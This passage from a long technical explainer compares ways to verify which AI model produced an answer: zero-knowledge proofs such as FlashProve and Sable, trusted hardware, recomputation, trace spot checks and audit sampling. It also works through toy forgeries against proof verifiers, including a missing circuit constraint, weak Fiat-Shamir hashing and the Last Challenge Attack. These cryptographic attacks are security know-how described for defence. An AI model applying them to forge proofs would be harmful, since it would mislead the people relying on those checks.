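| One matrix product | 204,138 s | 32–36 KB | 0.32 s |

The final proof stays the same size however long the computation was. Wang's design would merge proofs of separate parts of the model into a proof for each layer, then merge those into one proof for the whole model, but the paper reports times only for the separate parts. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with many matrix products, so a full proof at the reported speed would take years on one machine. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

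A faster approach is to prove the model with sum-check and use recursion only to shrink the result. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and checking it takes about 4.2 million runs of a hash function's inner step. Solberg has built a circuit for that step and measured a proving time of 2.8 microseconds per run, so the hashing would add about 12 seconds. The rest of the recursive proof has not been built yet. Campagnaro and colleagues note that some blockchain systems already wrap hash-based proofs in small pairing-based ones, which brings back the need for a secret setup and the vulnerability to quantum computers.

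Recursion also creates a problem for the random oracle assumption. The outer circuit has to contain the hash function's code, but a random oracle has no code. The usual security proof therefore no longer applies directly, and builders have to assume that the combination is as safe as its parts.

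## Proving the output of a large language model, and what it costs

A large language model uses the same kinds of operations as the toy recommender, but billions of them for every word. Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source code in November 2026. It proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open 400-billion-parameter model, without revealing the weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for one request of 1,024 tokens, or about nine seconds per request when it proves 24 together. Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress".

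### One request through FlashProve

Before any request arrives, the provider commits to the weights. FlashProve starts from a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converts it to integers. Its commitment is hash-based, like Sable's, but uses a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads 6.5 MB once.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the commitment's capacity at about 16 million requests. This agrees with Solberg's limit of 688,127 batches, at 24 requests per batch. One GPU making proofs nonstop would take almost five years to use up a commitment, while a service with 1,000 GPUs would take less than two days.

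The provider answers the request first and generates the proof afterwards. A model writing a reply must finish each token before starting the next, but the prover already has the whole text, so it can run all the tokens through the model in one pass. Servers process prompts the same way, in a step called *prefill*.

The prover needs the model's intermediate values from the pass three times: to commit to them, to answer the random challenges, and to open the positions that the verifier's checks require. Keeping them all in memory is impractical, because they take up several terabytes when the language model Qwen2.5-32B processes 16,384 tokens. Solberg's prover saves only the values passed from one layer to the next and recomputes the rest each time. For 4,096 tokens, recomputing takes about 42 milliseconds per layer, so doing it three times for all 64 layers accounts for about 8 of the proof's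 92.5 seconds.

FlashProve has a similar problem with the weights. At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take up 200 GB, but an H100, the Nvidia data-center GPU used in Anthropic's tests, has only 80 GB of memory. The prover therefore needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory to hold the weights and other data, and it sends the weights through the GPU one layer-sized piece at a time.

Batching spreads the time spent moving the weights over many requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a speed of 17 tokens a second for a single request and 111 for a batch of 24. The batch contains 24 times as many tokens but takes less than four times as long. A batch of 64 reaches only 123 tokens a second and is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

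Maverick also takes less computation to prove than its size suggests, because it is a *mixture of experts*. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Each token uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and the prover's work grows with the number used. The proof also has to show that the tokens went to the right experts. Solberg tested this in Sable by sending a token to an expert that the model had not selected, and the verifier rejected the proof.

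Using fewer parameters per token doesn't always shorten proving time by much. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, yet Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens takes 84.7 seconds, only 30% less than for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. This is partly because the work on attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones) and the commitment to all the weights don't shrink when the model uses fewer experts. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time than Sable does on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

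Once the prover has committed to the intermediate values, it can prove the layers. Sable works backward from the output, as GKR does, so each layer's proof starts from the claim left over from the previous proof. The proofs end at the model's first step, which looks up a list of numbers for each token in the text.

FlashProve's proof begins as an *interactive oracle proof*, in which the prover sends long messages and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places in them. Merkle trees and the Fiat-Shamir transform turn this exchange into a single file. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the file is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text. Pogorelec reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The customer doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights to check it.

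### What the proof leaves out

According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. News reports describe a proof as covering a whole reply. Any earlier part of the reply counts as part of the given text, so a provider could write most of a reply with a cheaper model and still prove that Maverick would have chosen the last token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule than requiring the top-ranked token each time.

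The looser rule probably exists because the integer model and the 16-bit original differ on at least 6.8% of tokens. If these differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies from the original would match the integer model's choices at every token.

FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that many chat services use. Sable checks it with little extra computation. When Sable proved 16 tokens sampled with a fixed seed, the sampling added 304 lookups to about 108 billion and had no measurable effect on the time. A FlashProve customer also can't detect that the provider cut an answer short, because the shortened reply passes as a complete one, whereas Sable proves that the model itself ended the reply.

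The 1,024-token limit rules out long documents and conversations. Raising it would make each token take longer to prove, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384. When Solberg tried a sequence of about 32,000 tokens, the 96 GB GPU ran out of memory.

### Overhead compared with what?

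According to Pogorelec, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running Maverick with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. vLLM ran on eight H100s with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the comparison is per GPU. The multiples depend on how well Anthropic's team tuned the vLLM server, since a slow server makes them smaller.

As a rough check using the published figures, multiplying FlashProve's 111 tokens a second by 72 to 94 gives about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens a second for each GPU running vLLM. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 34 billion, so each GPU performed 270 to 360 trillion operations a second. That is 14% to 18% of the roughly 2,000 trillion that Nvidia lists for an H100 at this precision. No server reaches the full rate, but one that reached 40% would raise the multiple to about 210.

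The baseline could also make the overhead of proving look too high. Song describes it as prefill, which processes many tokens at once. Generating a reply one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently, so the multiple would be lower if the baseline included that step.

Solberg's results show how much the measured overhead can depend on the baseline. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 50 times as long as running the same work on Solberg's own integer serving program, and about 90 times as long as running it on SGLang, a faster program that used 8-bit floating point. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the proof takes only 17 times as long as Solberg's program, because that program is very slow at generating tokens with this model. The multiple rises to 41 when the baseline is prefill alone.

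These multiples exclude the slowdown from serving an integer model, which occurs even when nobody asks for a proof. When handling 32 requests at a time, Solberg's program generated replies at 79% of the speed of 8-bit SGLang and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

### A budget for 1,000 answers

Suppose a customer wants FlashProve proofs for 1,000 requests, each with 1,024 tokens of prompt and answer together. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, so the budget is:

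- GPU time: 42 batches × 223 seconds = 9,366 seconds, or 2.6 hours on one H100
- Download: 1,000 × 18.78 MB = 18.78 GB, plus 6.5 MB for the commitment

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg uses for a different Nvidia card, the proofs would cost about $6.50, or less than a cent each. The vLLM server would need about two minutes of GPU time to process the same tokens.

The low price depends on full batches. A provider that proved each request separately would need more than 16 hours. With batches, the customer waits almost four minutes for a proof, plus the time the batch takes to fill.

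Checking takes more computer time than proving but runs on much cheaper hardware. Checking the 1,000 proofs one after another, with 24 threads working on each, would take 4.7 hours. Extra threads speed up a single check very little, so it is better to give each thread its own proof. The 24 threads could then finish in about 15 minutes if they didn't slow each other down.

This budget covers the default check of one token per request. Applying the strict check to every token of 500-token answers, with a separate full-size proof for each token, would take about 1,290 GPU-hours and 9.4 terabytes of downloads. The optional setting avoids this by covering the whole reply in one proof under the looser rule.

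### DeepProve and earlier systems

DeepProve, built by Gailly and colleagues, handles much smaller models but proves every generated token. A proof that followed the model's token-by-token generation would require a lot of computation. With a five-token prompt and a three-token reply, running the model from scratch for each new token means processing 5, then 6, then 7 tokens, or 18 in all. For a 1,000-token reply to a short prompt, the total is about half a million. Ordinary servers avoid this repetition by storing earlier results, but the proof would then have to show that each read from memory returned what the program had written there.

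DeepProve checks the finished text instead. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so one pass over the first seven tokens gives the same scores as the three separate runs. The proof shows that the reply's three tokens are the model's choices after the fifth, sixth and seventh tokens of the text, in that order.

DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. A 1,024-token reply would take about six minutes to prove with GPT-2 and twelve with Gemma 3. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems.

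zkLLM (2024) used sum-check for matrix products, lookup arguments for other functions and a separate protocol for attention. Its largest reported proof covered 2,048 tokens of LLaMa-2-13B and took 803 seconds, after a one-time commitment step that took 986 seconds. zkGPT (2025) proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor.

Sources disagree about how much zkGPT and zkLLM proved. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax. Solberg treats zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to prove the full 13-billion-parameter model.

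| System and model | Hardware | Tokens | Prover time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMa-2-13B | One A100 GPU | 2,048 | 803 s | Under 200 KB | — |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core processor | 1 | 21.8 s | — | — |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | — | Whole reply | 0.34 s per token | — | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | — | Whole reply | 0.70 s per token | — | 1–3.7 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s per request |
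| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 18.8 s |

The rows are not a ranking because the systems' proofs cover different work. FlashProve puts 24,576 tokens through the model but by default checks only 24 of them, one per request. Sable checks every generated token, but in this test it generated only 16, after a 4,080-token prompt. FlashProve's time also includes hiding the weights, which Sable doesn't do.

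Some of the differences also come from hardware. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but its GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as zkLLM's A100 and runs them at a higher clock speed.

### Making proofs cheaper

A prover can prove each layer separately, as in NanoZK. The prover commits to the values that pass between layers, then proves for each layer that the committed input gives the committed output. A machine needs only enough memory for one layer, and different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

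The extra commitments are small. Qwen2.5-32B passes 5,120 numbers per token from one layer to the next, or 21 million for a 4,096-token text, while Sable commits to about 1.3 billion intermediate values per layer. But the verifier receives 64 proofs instead of one, and it must check that each layer's input commitment matches the previous layer's output commitment. Otherwise, the provider could prove 64 unrelated computations. Recursion could merge the proofs into one.

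*zkComposer* (2026) also addresses the growth of the prover's memory use with the size of the computation, by dividing the construction of the proof into parts. Independent parts can run in parallel. This shortens the wait, but ten GPUs that finish in a tenth of the time still cost as much as one. DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the work among several machines, each of which needs less memory.

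Better programming can reduce the GPU time itself. Sable records the GPU's instructions for one layer and replays them for the other layers of the same shape, which cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds. Further changes cut it to 92.5 seconds. Solberg estimates from the GPU's published speeds that the same work should take about 38 seconds, give or take a factor of two. Even at 38 seconds, a proof would take about 36 times as long as running the model with 8-bit SGLang.

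The design of the model matters more for long texts. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of Sable's work. Some current models use sliding-window attention in most layers, which limits how far back each token's attention reaches and would remove most of that work. But a provider can't add it just for the proof, because that would change the model's answers.

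## Choosing between proofs, trusted hardware, recomputation and spot checks

According to Pogorelec's figures, generating a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating the answer, and few providers would use that much on every product recommendation. Methods that need less computation can also show which model produced an answer, but they require more trust or reveal more of the model.

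| Method | What the user must trust | Are the weights hidden from the checker? | Extra cost | When the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | The cryptography | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge | 72–94 times the GPU time | Minutes after the answer |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer and whoever can touch the machine | Yes | Low if the GPU supports it | Before sending the request |
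| Recomputation | Whoever reruns the model | No | About one more run | After the rerun |
| Opening random parts of a run | That the provider did not forge a record of the run | Only partly | Milliseconds | Almost at once |

A spot check can use any of these methods on a random sample of answers. This cuts the cost but leaves most answers unchecked.

### Letting the chip vouch for the software

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) runs software in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read or change. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, producing an *attestation*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how attestation works for a model on a GPU. Intel's TDX protects a virtual machine on the main processor, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the link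 between them. The user checks the signatures from the processor and the GPU, then compares the signed hash with the hash of the software they expect.

The attestation hash covers only what the machine loaded at launch. If the weights load later, the attested program has to check them against a published hash. The program also has to sign every answer with a key that never leaves the TEE, or the provider could attest one machine and send answers from another.

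The manufacturer's certificate is the user's only evidence that a signature came from a real chip. If the manufacturer certified a key that didn't belong to a real chip, whoever held that key could falsely attest to running any software.

Physical access is a more immediate danger. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the fact that current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. An attacker who extracted the signing key this way could produce false attestations. Preventing the attacks requires changes to the processor.

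*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centers are harder to attack. The guards help against outsiders, but here the user needs protection from the provider. They offer that only if they work for someone else, such as a cloud company that rents machines to the provider.

TEEs have low overhead in Peng and colleagues' comparison of security techniques, but the overhead depends on the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran model benchmarks inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use CPUs. The runs cost 2.2 times as much as on an unprotected CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU.

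### Running the model again

A second party with the weights can rerun the request and compare answers. This works well only if an honest rerun gives the same result, which floating-point rounding can prevent.

The number of requests a server handles together affects the rounding because the server combines them into one matrix, and the math library chooses its routine based on the matrix's shape. Different routines may add the same numbers in a different order.

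These differences are repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified serving programs on rented Nvidia GPUs and got results identical to the last bit when these conditions stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format the provider uses
- the way the provider splits the model across GPUs
- the software versions
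- the number of requests processed together at each step

The only true randomness came from routines where parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some models with integer weights used these routines. One version of Qwen3-8B gave different results on each run with one routine but identical results with another.

Most of the conditions rarely change, so the provider only has to log one extra number per step, the batch size. An earlier solution made results independent of batch size but reduced the server's throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek reports that the routines for its V4 models also make results independent of batch size, with minimal overhead.

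The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step on the GPU. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million of the GPU's values exactly. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, though Cankaya expects extending it to need no new kinds of arithmetic.

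Requiring an exact match leaves a dishonest provider very little room to cheat. Storing the model's weights in fewer bits would almost certainly change some bits of the intermediate results, even if the model produced the same text. The provider can attach to each answer a hash of one intermediate result from late in the computation, which the checker then recomputes.

The checker still has to see the weights and the user's request. That is no problem for a reseller of a public model, but a provider with a secret model would have to give an auditor a copy. To avoid this, they can use the arrangement in *Attestable Audits*, which runs the auditor's code and the provider's model together inside a TEE.

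### Opening random parts of one run

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a small part of the run. The provider commits to its weights in advance and, after each answer, to the *trace*, the list of every intermediate value. The user then picks a random output value, and the provider opens that value, the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them. The user redoes this calculation, picks one of the values that fed into it, and repeats the check layer by layer back to the input.

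In the toy recommender, the trace is the user's numbers, (2, 1), and the four scores. If the user picks B, the provider opens B's score of 8 and its weights, (4, 0), and the user checks that 2·4 + 1·0 = 8.

The check follows a whole path because scattered checks tend to miss a substituted model. Two models often compute similar values in their early layers and differ mainly in the later ones. In a test, the team trained two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. Although both models recognized the dogs, their values differed measurably along all 176,100 paths.

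Another comparison was between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, a further-trained model with very similar weights. The average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. Neither comparison involved a lower-precision copy of the same model, which a provider trying to save money would be likely to substitute. The copy's values would stay closer to the original's, so the check might not distinguish the differences from the rounding error it has to tolerate from honest providers.

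Committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds, about 67,000 times as long, to prove the same model on the same machine. But the trace covered only 64 tokens. If zkLLM's run covered 2,048 tokens, as its largest published test did, committing would be about 2,000 times faster per token. The user's check took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the opened data came to 3.4 MB, compared with 183 KB for zkLLM's proof.

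In exchange, the user gets a much weaker guarantee. The theory covers a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace, but a provider could instead run the right model and alter one value. If the provider in the toy example raises only D's score, from 5 to 9, a single random path has a one in four chance of catching it. In a layer of 4,096 values, the chance falls to one in 4,096. Catching such a change half the time would take about 2,800 paths, which would pass through half the values in the layer and reveal their weights.

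Changing one value in the middle of a large model may not produce the answer the provider wants. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B by adjusting values step by step towards a chosen output, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. They leave open whether a cleverer attack would work, and say the chance of detection could be very low for language models.

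They also describe a stronger check for users who can hire two providers and trust that at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the user compares the providers' traces at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step on which the providers disagree, and the user redoes only that step. This works only if honest providers' traces match bit for bit, so the providers need to keep the conditions on Cankaya's list the same.

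### Auditing one answer in a hundred

Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of an audit, and an audit always exposes a substitution. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for one answer escapes 99% of the time. If it does so 500 times, the chance that it is never caught is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

The number of honest answers doesn't matter. The 500 substitutions could be among ten thousand answers or ten million.

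| Share of answers audited | Extra GPU time with full proofs | Extra GPU time with reruns | Substitutions that give a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 72–94% | 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 7–9 times | 10% | 29 |

The calculation holds only if the provider fixes its answers before anyone draws the sample. It can do this by publishing a single hash that commits to all of the day's answers, together with the hashes or traces an audit would need. Each customer should check that the hash covers their own answer, because the provider could otherwise leave out the substituted answers. A missing record has to count as a failed audit.

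The sample must also be unpredictable. If the provider knew that auditors would check every hundredth request, it could answer those honestly and use a different model for the other 99%. The auditors can draw the sample with a random number that nobody knows until the provider has published the hash.

Substitutions may also come in groups. To catch a provider that misreports 0.1% of its answers, Cankaya proposes rerunning 50 batches of 64 answers each. This would have a 96% chance of detection if the 3,200 answers were independent samples. But a server normally runs a whole batch through one model, so a provider that switched models would probably replace whole batches. If it replaced 0.1% of them, checking 50 would catch it only about 5% of the time. Drawing each of the 3,200 answers from a different batch would bring the chance back to 96%. This may not take much more work, since the text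 of the other requests in a batch never affected an answer in Cankaya's tests.

Audits can deter a provider from cheating to save a little money on many answers, but they don't protect any single important one. If a manufacturer offers $1,000 for one false recommendation to a hospital's purchasing department, a provider that has 1% of its answers audited will probably get away with it. The penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to make the bribe unprofitable, and even then the hospital might learn of the substitution only after buying the equipment. The hospital should ask for a proof that the recommendation came from the stated model before acting on it.

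### Reading a vendor's figures: Attestable

On August 11, 2026, the Israeli startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding. Its founders include two former employees of StarkWare, a company that develops cryptographic proofs. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports Attestable's claim of a mathematical breakthrough. Researchers had been publishing proofs for language models since 2024, but the launch post said "We solved it" of practical zero-knowledge proofs, which it described as having been "considered impossible."

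The company is more cautious in its technical post, where it calls the benchmarks "alpha results", as quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. The benchmarks used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100 GPU. The prover handled 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens, which would take about five minutes, and 77 tokens a second for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. It accepts at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can handle, and converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers.

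These speeds are believable, because Sable's times for a model of similar size work out to 41 and 65 tokens a second, though on a different GPU and without hiding the weights. The proof size of 4 to 8 MiB and the checking time of less than 0.7 seconds are more surprising, since both are far below Sable's.

The gap could come from a better design or from weaker security, because a prover that opens fewer positions produces a smaller proof. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning that a forgery should take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. But noze found that the post doesn't name the proof system or give the number of positions opened, so outsiders can't check the claim. As of August 12, the company also hadn't released anything that would let them rerun the benchmarks. A buyer should ask for the missing proof details, the means to rerun the benchmarks, and the accuracy of the 8-bit model.

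Academic figures need the same care. noze cites a paper that reports a slowdown "on the order of" 1,000 times, but the paper's own timings are 0.6 seconds to prove and 0.008 seconds to run, a ratio of 75.

### Which method to use

| Stakes of one answer | What must stay private | Volume | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | High | Rerun a random 1% and require an exact match |
| Low | The weights | High | Commit to every answer and prove a random 0.1% |
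| Low | Nothing, but the user wants an immediate check on a weak device | Any | Open random paths through the trace |
| Medium | The weights, and the user's data even from the provider | High | Trusted hardware in a data center the provider doesn't control |
| High | Nothing | Low | Have two independent parties run the model, and find the first disagreement if they differ |
| High | The weights | Low | A full zero-knowledge proof of each answer before anyone acts on it |
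| High | The weights, with texts too long for current provers | Low | Trusted hardware, plus a rerun by an auditor who may see the model |

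## Running the check, and how a false claim could pass it

A hospital that asks for a full proof before buying equipment still has to check the proof properly. A mistake in the check, or in the software that runs it, can let a false claim through even if the mathematics behind the proof is correct.

### What the recipient does

In the toy recommender, the user (2, 1) receives the recommendation B, the four scores and a proof. The user then takes five steps:

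1. Get the commitment to the weights from the auditor who published it, or from another place the provider doesn't control. If the weights are public, the user can compute it instead.
2. Confirm that the circuit is the agreed one. Here it multiplies, adds and recommends the highest score. For a real model, the user compares the verifying key with one that they, or someone they trust, generated from the published architecture.
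3. Recompute the challenges, which should be (3, 5) and 4.
4. Run the verifier, which tests the sum-check polynomial and the opening of the commitment.
5. Compare the input and output in the proof with the numbers the user sent and the item on the screen.

The last step is easy to skip because the software has already reported a valid proof. A dishonest provider could send user (2, 1) a valid proof that D wins for user (1, 2), and a verifying program that reads the input from the same file as the proof would accept it. The program should instead take the request and the answer from the user's own records. The verifier in Song's system needs the model's commitment, the request, the visible response and the proof.

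Comparing text takes more care than comparing numbers, because if two different requests were encoded as the same bytes, a proof for one would also pass for the other. Song's format therefore gives every request a unique encoding, which distinguishes even a missing field from an empty one.

The user also has to check the verifier's settings. Song's proofs check a random sample of the computation, and at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10%, along with the matching limit on skipped computation, raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Both limits are part of the public claim, so a user who doesn't read them could accept a much weaker guarantee than they expected.

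A damaged download or an outdated commitment also makes the check fail, so a rejected proof doesn't always mean that the provider cheated. The user should ask for a new proof and ignore the recommendation until one passes.

### A condition missing from the circuit

If the provider keeps the scores secret, the circuit has to pick the winner itself. It range-checks the winner's lead over each other item, first subtracting 1 if the other item comes earlier in the list, so that ties go to the earlier item.

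Suppose the developer forgets the range check on C's lead over item B. For the user (2, 1), C scores 6, and its adjusted leads over A and D are 0 and 1, which both pass. Its adjusted lead over B is 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, which is 94 modulo 97. That is far outside the range, but without the check, the provider can still prove that C came first.

The proof correctly shows that C meets every condition in the circuit, but the circuit is missing one condition, so a larger prime or a better hash function wouldn't help.

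Ordinary testing misses this kind of bug because every honest answer still has a valid proof, so developers have to test false answers too. In the toy example, they could try to prove that each of the four items is the right recommendation for the same user. Exactly one attempt should succeed, but with this bug both B and C would pass for the user (2, 1). Song tried 14 kinds of cheating on a proof of a small language model, and the verifier rejected all of them. Such tests cover only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to try.

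A mathematical proof can cover the rest. Solberg proves that each building block of Sable's circuit has exactly one output that meets its conditions. A second theorem shows that the equations hold for ordinary integers whenever they hold modulo the prime, so a provider can't exploit numbers that wrap around. Both theorems are about the conditions in the paper, and a programmer could still leave a condition out of the code.

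### Challenges that ignore part of the claim

The Fiat-Shamir transform is safe only if the provider must fix its claim before it learns the challenges. If the toy example's software leaves the four scores out of the first hash, the provider can compute the point (3, 5) before deciding which scores to report.

The true scores give −37 at that point. So do the scores 0, 10, 11 and 13:

8·0 − 10·10 − 12·11 + 15·13 = −37

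The provider reports these false scores, which make D the winner. It can then carry out the rest of the proof honestly, because the value at (3, 5) really is −37, or 60 modulo 97. A larger prime wouldn't prevent this, since the provider would still have four scores to adjust and only one equation to satisfy.

*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes the usual distinction between *weak Fiat-Shamir*, where the hash leaves out some or all of the public inputs, and *strong Fiat-Shamir*, where it covers the full public statement. The paper cites earlier work on faulty uses of the transform in the voting system Helios and in the proof systems Bulletproofs and Plonk. The remedy is to hash the whole claim first and then add each of the prover's messages in order.

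### The Last Challenge Attack

Software can hash the whole public claim but omit one of the prover's later messages from the hash. Ciobotaru and colleagues report such a flaw in a Plonk verifier for Linea, a network built on Ethereum. An audit found the flaw in September 2023, before the verifier was released.

The Plonk verifier checks the values of KZG commitments at two points, with a separate opening proof for each point. To save work, it merges the two checks into one by multiplying the second by a random number u and adding it to the first. The audited software computed u without hashing the two opening proofs, so a dishonest prover could learn u first and then choose opening proofs that pass the merged check.

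The earlier polynomial P(x) = 5 + 8x + 6x² + 5x³ shows how this works. Modulo 97, its value is 24 at x = 3 and 44 at x = 5. Suppose the secret point from the setup is 2, where P is 85. The provider falsely claims that P(3) is 25 and correctly claims that P(5) is 44. Calling the two opening proofs W₁ and W₂, the separate checks would be

85 − 25 = (2 − 3)·W₁ and 85 − 44 = (2 − 5)·W₂

A provider that doesn't know the secret point can't find a W₁ that passes the first check. The merged check is

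60 + 41u = (2 − 3)·W₁ + u·(2 − 5)·W₂

If the provider knows that u is 4, it can choose W₁ = −4W₂. The terms containing the secret point then cancel, because 2·W₁ + 4·2·W₂ is zero. This leaves 30 = −8W₂ modulo 97, so W₂ is 69 and W₁ is 15. The merged check passes, although these numbers fail both separate checks. If u had been 7, the two sides would have been 56 and 88, and the forgery would have failed.

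The provider can do all of this with hidden numbers, since it only has to add them and multiply them by known ones. The published attack is slightly more general and works for almost any u. Ciobotaru and colleagues wrote a program that forges a proof for any public input the attacker chooses. The flawed verifier accepts the proof every time, so a provider whose proofs were checked by such a verifier could "prove" any recommendation.

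The maintainers of gnark, the software library that contained the flaw, released a security advisory in October 2023. The fix hashes both opening proofs before computing u. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that developers may take less care with a number like u because only the verifier uses it.

### A circuit that computes its own challenges

Even strong Fiat-Shamir can fail if an attacker designs the circuit, as Khovratovich and colleagues showed for GKR in *How to Prove False Statements*.

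Many circuits output a list of errors, and the prover claims that all of them are zero. The verifier compares the claimed list with the circuit's real output at one random point. At (3, 5), the errors 5, 4, 0 and 0 give the same value as four zeros, because 8·5 − 10·4 = 0. In a live exchange, this would hardly ever help a cheating prover, because the verifier picks the point after the prover has fixed everything else.

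With Fiat-Shamir, the point comes from a public hash function, and a circuit can compute that function too. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The circuit takes the prover's private data and computes the commitment to them, just as the prover does.
2. It hashes the commitment with the rest of the claim, which gives the verifier's first challenge, say (3, 5).
3. It outputs errors that are not all zero but cancel at that point, such as 5, 4, 0 and 0.
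4. The prover claims that every error is zero, then follows the rest of the protocol honestly.

The verifier computes the same point and finds that the claimed list of zeros evaluates to 0 there. It receives a truthful proof that the circuit's output also evaluates to 0 there, so it accepts the false claim.

Replacing one hash function with another doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can build a new circuit around the replacement. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that an attacker can take any circuit and any output, right or wrong, and build a second circuit that computes the same function but for which the verifier accepts a proof of that output. An auditor who only ran the second circuit on test inputs would find nothing wrong.

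The attacker has to choose the circuit, which limits the danger for a known model. The toy's circuit multiplies, adds and compares, but doesn't compute a hash. If users or an auditor generate the circuit themselves from a published architecture, the provider can't substitute a rigged one.

The provider of a secret model still chooses its weights, and in principle a neural network with suitable weights can imitate the logic gates of a hash function. For this attack, the network would also have to compute the commitment to its own weights, which probably takes far more operations than the network performs for one answer.

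The risk is greater when the provider keeps the program secret, as Buterin's proposal would allow a social network to do for a year or two. Nobody outside the company could then check whether the circuit computes its own challenges. Circuits for recursive proofs contain the hash function for a legitimate reason, so an auditor has to check what they do with the hashes, not just whether they compute any.

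One repair is to choose a hash function that takes more layers to compute than the circuit has, but recursive proofs would then require more computation. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another repair that combines Fiat-Shamir with a new kind of proof of work. They proved it secure in an idealized model that captures attacks of this type, but not for any real hash function.

### Proving that the verifier is correct

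Formal verification can rule out many of these mistakes. Developers write the protocol and its security theorems in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step of the proofs. Someone trying to prove the flawed Plonk verifier sound would have been unable to finish, because the argument requires u to be random after the prover has fixed both opening proofs.

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve has two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a C++ one for everyday use. The developers have proved that the Lean verifier accepts only claims covered by their soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but a forgery that exploits a bug in the C++ code might not resemble any of the tests. A hospital about to spend millions could run both and act only if both accept.

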